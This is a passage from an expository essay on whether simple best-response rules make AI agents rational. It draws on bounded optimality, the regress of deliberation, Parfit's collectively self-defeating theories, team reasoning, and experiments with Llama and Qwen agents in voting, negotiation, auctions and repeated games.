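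With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, groups of agents that sought consensus did better on tests of knowledge, while groups that voted usually did better on tests of reasoning. On a hard test of specialist knowledge, consensus averaged 36% and voting 31%. On a reading test, voting scored 57 out of 100 and consensus 44. No method was best on every test, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

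The agents agreed with each other readily. On one general knowledge test, 80% of the discussions that required a majority ended in the first round. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they approved so many that 59% of the discussions reached the fifth round. This readiness to agree undermines the jury theorem's assumption that voters judge independently. Nearly all methods gave better results when every agent had to draft its own answer before seeing the others'.

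Kaesberg measured the accuracy of the final answers and did not measure whether agents voted strategically. The benefit of a group may also shrink as models improve. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a single agent that reasoned step by step beat the average for both voting and consensus on five of the seven tests.

### Bargaining and bidding

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. The first agent valued a unit of good A at 2 and a unit of good B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150. If each takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200. This division is also the Nash bargaining solution if both get nothing when they fail to agree.

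Two Llama models mostly missed this opportunity in 30 negotiations per condition. In free conversation, their deals were worth about 75% of the maximum, no more than an even split would have been. Strict rules for offers and replies raised this to about 83% with the stronger model, Llama 4 Scout, but hardly changed it with Llama 3.1 8B. Both models reached a deal in every negotiation under these rules. Both agents would have gained from a better trade, so the low figures reflect a failure to find one, not a conflict of interest. More capable models may find such trades more easily. In a harder task, where three agents had to agree on who would do which jobs, only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded, but Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the rigid message format contributed to the failures.

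In another experiment, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a best response in such an auction whatever the others do, because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. As the bidder with the value of 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the bidder with the highest value won every auction.

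Albayaydh and Zhao treat the inexact bids as a failure of the auction's incentives. But if the other agents bid close to their values of 65 and 40, a bid of 75 or 100 wins at the same price as a bid of 90. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B's bids were still best responses to the bids it faced. It would have done worse only against a rival who bid between its own bid and 90. A test in which rivals sometimes bid in that range could show whether a model understands the rule or merely bids close enough.

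## Is an agent that follows such a rule rational?

In the trading auction, the second agent gives way as soon as its stepwise payoff favours doing so. It follows the rule exactly, but by Simon's standard it is rational only if a single comparison counts as appropriate deliberation. The argument that it does starts from the limits every agent faces.

### What nobody can compute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economics as one that has complete information about its options, foresees all their consequences, and can solve whatever optimisation problem results. No real agent could meet this standard, so it seems unreasonable to call one irrational for falling short of it.

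Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, show that even the more modest demand that an agent maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed so far, is too strong, because computation takes time and the situation changes while the agent computes. A chess program could in principle find the best move by examining every possible continuation, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time.

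They propose to judge programs instead of individual choices. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the situations the machine will face. In symbols, it is the program l that maximises

V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M,

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and V is the average value of running l in the set of situations E. Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many.

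One of their examples is a machine that reads addresses on letters and has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three ways to read an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 per letter if they finish in time. If letters arrive every 8 seconds, the slowest method is best. But if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest method finishes in time only 30% of the time and is worth 0.21 on average, while the 5-second method is worth 0.25. The machine can't then be faulted for using the 5-second method, even though the slowest one is more accurate.

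This argument defends agents with limits, but not every rule they might follow. It excuses the second agent's early concession only if no program the agent could run would do better. Refusing once or twice more before conceding takes hardly any computation, so the agent's computational limits don't excuse conceding early.

### Deciding how long to decide

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, discusses the difficulty with advising an agent to weigh the benefits of further thought against the effort it takes. Choosing a route takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into choosing it. An agent that wanted to put the right amount of effort into that second problem would face a third, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that the problem of how to deliberate is often harder than the original one. A chess program that tried to work out which positions were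 most worth examining could use up its time before examining any of them.

An agent must therefore eventually act on a rule that it has not shown to be optimal. A local best response is a natural place to stop, since it takes little computation and at least accounts for the agent's own payoffs. But the regress implies only that deliberation must stop somewhere, and tossing a coin or looking two steps ahead would also end it.

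The regress may also be less serious than it looks. In a 1991 model by the economist Barton Lipman, the levels of deliberation converge under certain conditions, so adding another would change nothing. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by leaving the comparison of programs to the designer. If the effort of testing a better program offsets the improvement it brings over 1,000 decisions, the testing is worthwhile once the agent has made more than 1,000. The designer also has limited time and may have to settle for a merely good program, but the agent doesn't have to repeat the inquiry at every step.

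An agent can also consider one small change at a time without judging it by a local payoff. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that a realistic agent can't aim to find optimal plans, and proposes what it calls locally global planning, in which the agent keeps an overall plan and looks for limited changes that would improve the plan as a whole. A local best response limits both the search and the payoff, but an agent's limited resources for deliberation directly excuse only the limited search.

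### When a limited agent does better

A bolder defence is that limits can be an advantage. Fully rational players who know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times defect in every round. They defect in the last round because nothing can follow it, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman on players with limited memory. If each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. In the simplest case, a player that can't count to 100 can't plan to defect in round 100. Both players must be limited for this to work, since one that could count would gain by defecting at the end.

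*Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* argues that evolution may favour less rational players. Two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each hunt a hare alone. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the other gets T. In the standard game, 1 > T ≥ 0 > S. The model instead uses 1 > 0 > S > T, on the grounds that early humans cared so much about their reputation that they would rather be cheated than cheat.

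The result depends on this change. Suppose a player imagines trying each action once and thinks the other hunter will cooperate with probability p. With the altered payoffs, cooperating does better if she imagines it against a cooperator. It also does better if she imagines cooperating against a defector and defecting against a cooperator, because S is better than T. Cooperating therefore does better with probability p + p(1 − p), which is more than p, so cooperation grows from any starting point above zero. In the standard game, S is the worst payoff, so cooperating does better only if she imagines it against a cooperator. This happens with probability p, so sampling does not make cooperation grow.

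The model compares these samplers with players who maximise expected utility. Before each pair plays, both players revise their beliefs about each other in thought until the beliefs settle. If S is −1 and T is −1.5, a maximiser cooperates only if she thinks the other will do so with a probability above 2/7. Two maximisers who both start with more pessimistic beliefs hunt alone and get 0, whereas two samplers with the same beliefs cooperate and get 1. A population of samplers therefore resists a small group of maximisers at every combination of S and T that fits the altered order. For most combinations, a small group of samplers can also invade a population of maximisers. Samplers who try each action once even resist those who try each action twice.

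These payoffs are averages that weight all starting beliefs equally, even very pessimistic ones. If most hunters began by expecting cooperation, maximisers would cooperate as well and samplers would have little or no advantage. The model also simplifies how beliefs change, by having players respond to an average belief instead of averaging their responses to many different ones. Its maximisers are also not fully rational in a demanding sense, because they respond to their current belief without considering how play will develop. A player who understood that a sampler would eventually cooperate would cooperate from the start.

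Maximisers with an equally short view do badly in the simulation of repeated bargaining in *Rationality in context* (Klein, Marx and Scheller 2020). Two agents can produce 4 units per round once they agree how to divide them. Each begins by demanding 3 and decides in advance how many rounds to go without agreement before settling for 1. Suppose they are together for 10 rounds. If one agent gives in after two rounds and the other would have given in after three, the first earns 1 in each of the remaining eight rounds, or 8 in total. Had it held out for four rounds, it would have earned 3 in each of seven rounds, or 21. But it doesn't find this out, because an agent that gives in learns only that its opponent was prepared to wait longer, not how much longer.

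The simulated population of 100 agents contained five types. One type, the maximisers, chose how long to hold out by maximising their expected earnings from the current partner. Experimenters did the same 90% of the time, but in the other 10% they never gave in, so they learned exactly how long their opponents would hold out. In every setting tested, experimenters earned more than maximisers. To check whether toughness alone explained the difference, Klein and colleagues added agents that behaved like experimenters but ignored what they learned from the games in which they never gave in. These agents earned less than the experimenters, so the information itself was valuable.

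Klein and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is too narrow a standard and that rationality also requires an agent to gather good evidence. An orthodox economist could reply that the maximisers only maximised over too short a period, since someone maximising lifetime income would value information and experiment too. Either way, the maximisers err by choosing the best action for the present game and ignoring its effect on later ones. Local best-response rules have the same weakness, so the simulation is evidence against them.

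Another result is more favourable to simple rules. When agents had to pay a moderate cost of living and dropped out if their money ran out, those that always gave in at once earned the least on average but were the most likely to survive. Agents that started rich survived about equally often, whatever their type. Giving in early can thus be sensible for an agent that couldn't survive long without income, even if a richer agent with the same goals should hold out.

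### A payoff narrow enough to excuse anything

Almost any act is a best response to some sufficiently narrow payoff. If a chess player's payoff is only the material she captures on her current move, and the only piece she can capture is a pawn, then taking the pawn is her best move even if it loses her queen. So if a designer may choose the payoff after seeing the behaviour, calling the behaviour a best response doesn't show that it is rational.

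The problem arises because classical rationality selects the best means to a goal but doesn't specify what the goal should be. For this reason, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi called it "an empty shell" in a panel discussion published in *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998). He wanted to stop economists from assuming that rational agents must be selfish. But the theory also gives no grounds for rejecting short-sighted goals.

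Defenders can answer that the rule forbids some choices once the payoff is fixed in advance. In the auction, the rule requires the second agent to name option 2 on its second turn, so naming option 1 again would break it. An observer who knew the costs could check whether the agent followed the rule.

This makes the rule testable, but to call it rational we also need a reason to think that maximising the narrow payoff will serve the agent's real goal. Simon asked for the same kind of reason from anyone who optimises in a simplified model. The stepwise payoff would be exactly the right thing to maximise if the auction were about to stop, but the second agent normally has no reason to believe that it is.

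### Holding out in the auction

How much the second agent loses by looking only one step ahead is easy to calculate. Each time an agent names an option, it promises the other one more unit of the asset if that option wins, and the auction ends when both agents name the same option and their offers start to repeat. Option 1 costs the agents 10 and 7, option 2 costs them 4 and 9, and they value a unit at 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the first agent follows the rule, while the second insists on option 1 for some extra turns before it accepts option 2:

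| Extra turns of insisting | Winning option | Payment | First agent's final cost | Second agent's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | First pays 1 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| One | 2 | First pays 2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Two | 2 | First pays 3 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Three | 1 | Second pays 3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

With two extra turns, the second agent receives 3 units instead of 1 and reduces its cost from 7.8 to 5.4. But each time it names option 1, it increases what it would pay if option 1 won. After the third extra turn, each agent has promised the other 4 units for its preferred option. The first agent compares a cost of 6.8 for option 1 with 7.2 for option 2, and names option 1. This reduces the second agent's promise to 3 units, the offers repeat, and the auction ends. The second agent gets the option it named, at a cost of 7 + 3 × 1.2 = 10.6.

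Whether the second agent is at fault for conceding at once depends on what it knows. If it knew the first agent's costs and how much that agent values the asset, it could work out with a little arithmetic that it should hold out for exactly two extra turns, and conceding sooner would be hard to call appropriate. But these figures are private in the auction. Without them, the third extra turn is a gamble that could reduce its cost from 5.4 to 4.2 or raise it to 10.6.

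An agent that meets the same partner in many auctions has less of an excuse for following the rule. Simon's subjects had good reason to look for a pattern at first, but not after hundreds of failures. Similarly, an agent that has conceded immediately a hundred times has had plenty of chances to find out what happens if it waits.

Im and colleagues have a practical reason to want agents to follow the rule. Their proof that the auction always ends in agreement assumes that no agent holds out indefinitely. If both agents did, their promises would keep growing and the offers would never repeat. So the rule may be a good one for a designer to enforce, even if a particular agent would have good reason to break it.

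### Sound steps with a bad result

Each spring owner gains by switching from selling 3 to selling 4, but once both have switched, each earns 16 instead of 18. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if each person's aims are worse achieved when everyone successfully follows it than when no one does. For the spring owners, both the pursuit of self-interest and the local best response are self-defeating in this sense.

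Parfit did not think this objection refutes the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interest. The theory is about what each person has reason to do individually. A spring owner earns more by selling 4 than by selling 3, whether the rival sells 3 or 4, so selling 4 succeeds by the theory's own standard. Parfit considered the objection far more damaging to a moral code, because a code is meant for everyone to follow together.

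A designer who installs the same rule in every agent is in a similar position to someone who proposes a code. The designer can't defend the result by saying that each agent did the best it could given what the others did, because the designer also decided what the others would do. The agents on the ring who all switch from A to B, and end up with 14 instead of 20, may each be blameless, but their designer could have given them another rule.

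Castelfranchi described two ways to reconcile individual rationality with group interests. A designer can add external rewards and penalties, such as a tax on pollution, or make concern for the group one of the agents' own goals. An agent that has this concern is just as rational, since it still does what best serves its goals. The economist Ken Binmore, another member of the panel, objected that a workable society can't rely on people being saints and that only equilibria can last. This objection is strong where people or firms choose their own goals, but weaker if one designer writes all the agents and nobody else can replace them.

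A single agent can also do badly over time even if each of its choices is sound. Klein and colleagues' maximisers made the best choice in every game, given what they believed. But their choices kept them from learning how soon their opponents would give in, so their beliefs stayed wrong and made their later choices worse.

### Playing one round at a time

Agents that expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it, but an agent whose rule counts only the present round ignores such threats. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) examines the consequences. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator loses 5. Suppose a player who has been exploited defects for the next three rounds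 and then forgives. Defecting once against this player gains 2 now but loses at least 3 in each of those three rounds. An agent that considers only the current round counts the gain of 2 but ignores the later loss of at least 9.

Kang proves that agents who learn to predict each other's next action and best-respond to it eventually reach a Nash equilibrium of the single round, which in this game is mutual defection. Agents that instead infer each other's whole strategy and plan ahead come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be a cooperative one. The proof excludes some games and assumes that each agent's prior beliefs don't rule out what the others do, which is hard to guarantee when the others are learning too.

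Kang also tested both approaches with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five games of at least 200 rounds. Every agent received the same hint that its partner would probably follow a particular cooperative pattern. In rounds 190 to 200, agents that predicted their partner's next action and responded to it never followed the pattern in any game. Agents that inferred a strategy and planned ahead followed it at least 99.5% of the time. When agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations, the planners followed the pattern only 73% to 79% of the time, and the one-step agents did so at most 15% of the time.

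The planners also had help that these figures don't reflect. They chose their partner's strategy from a short list, and a simulation then compared possible plans for them. A short horizon also can't explain every failure of the one-step agents. In Battle of the Sexes, one of the games tested, two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. In every cooperative pattern that Kang describes for this game, each player's action is already a best response to the other's in that round. An agent that predicted its partner correctly could have followed any of these patterns without looking ahead, so the one-step agents must have had some other difficulty there.

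The objection is serious for agents that deal with each other repeatedly, such as airlines whose aircraft share the same waypoints every day. It doesn't apply to agents that will never meet again and whose choices take effect at once. A designer may even want some agents to ignore the future, such as sellers who are meant to compete.

### Other standards an agent could meet

These objections leave open whether another standard, such as bounded optimality, would do better. When the first agent in the auction names option 2 a second time, it shows that option 2 is worth more than 2 units to it. Suppose the second agent thinks every value between 2 and 20 units is equally likely, and must choose a program that insists on option 1 for a set number of extra turns. Its expected final cost is 7.80 with no extra turns, 6.78 with one, 6.16 with two, 5.93 with three and 6.11 with four, so the bounded-optimal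 program insists for three. The true value is 7.5 units, so that program ends up with a cost of 10.6, which is worse than if it had conceded at once. The agent still chose well given what it believed, like the doctor whose well-chosen treatment fails.

The answer depends on what the agent expects to face and how the other agents behave. If the value could be at most 12 units, two extra turns would be best. If a designer knew that second agents usually insist for three turns, they might build a first agent that never gives way, which would change the best program for the second agent. Bounded optimality makes each designer's problem well defined once the other programs are fixed. But when several designers choose at once, each needs a best response to the others' programs, so the designers face Simon's problem of outguessing one another.

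Having no regret is a less demanding standard, because an agent can check it from its own record. The two neighbours who keep changing colour together fail it. However, the usual measure of regret takes the others' past actions as given, just as a local best response takes their present actions as given. Two spring owners who each sell 4 in every round have no regret, because neither could have earned more than 16 against a rival who always sold 4. But a seller who had committed to 6 could have induced the rival to sell 3, and earned 18, which this measure does not count. Similarly, a second agent that always concedes early could look back at the first agent's actual offers and not notice that refusing would have improved them.

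A team reasoner asks which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part in it. Radzvilas (2016), in *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, discusses team reasoning as a response to games with more than one rational solution. The simplest is Hi-Lo, in which two players get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Low is the best response for a player who expects the other to choose low, so best-response reasoning can't exclude it, even though high seems the obvious choice. Making the players more altruistic wouldn't help, because if each cared about the total payoff, low would still be the best response to low, bringing 2 instead of 0. A team reasoner chooses high in Hi-Lo and A on the ring with A and B, and she sells 3 at the springs.

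Her choice at the springs is good only if her rival reasons the same way. If the rival sells 4, she earns 15 and the rival earns 20. Team reasoners therefore need some assurance that the others reason as they do, and they need to know each other's payoffs to work out what is best for the group.

They may also disagree about what "best for the group" means. Some theories of team reasoning require an outcome to be mutually advantageous, so that no member has to sacrifice for the others. In the auction example, option 2 has the lowest total cost, but without a side payment it leaves the second agent worse off than a coin toss would. Many payments would make both agents better off. Radzvilas uses bargaining theory to say which mutually advantageous outcome such agents should choose, but concludes that neither team reasoning nor the related idea of imagining what the players would agree on fully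 explains how people coordinate.
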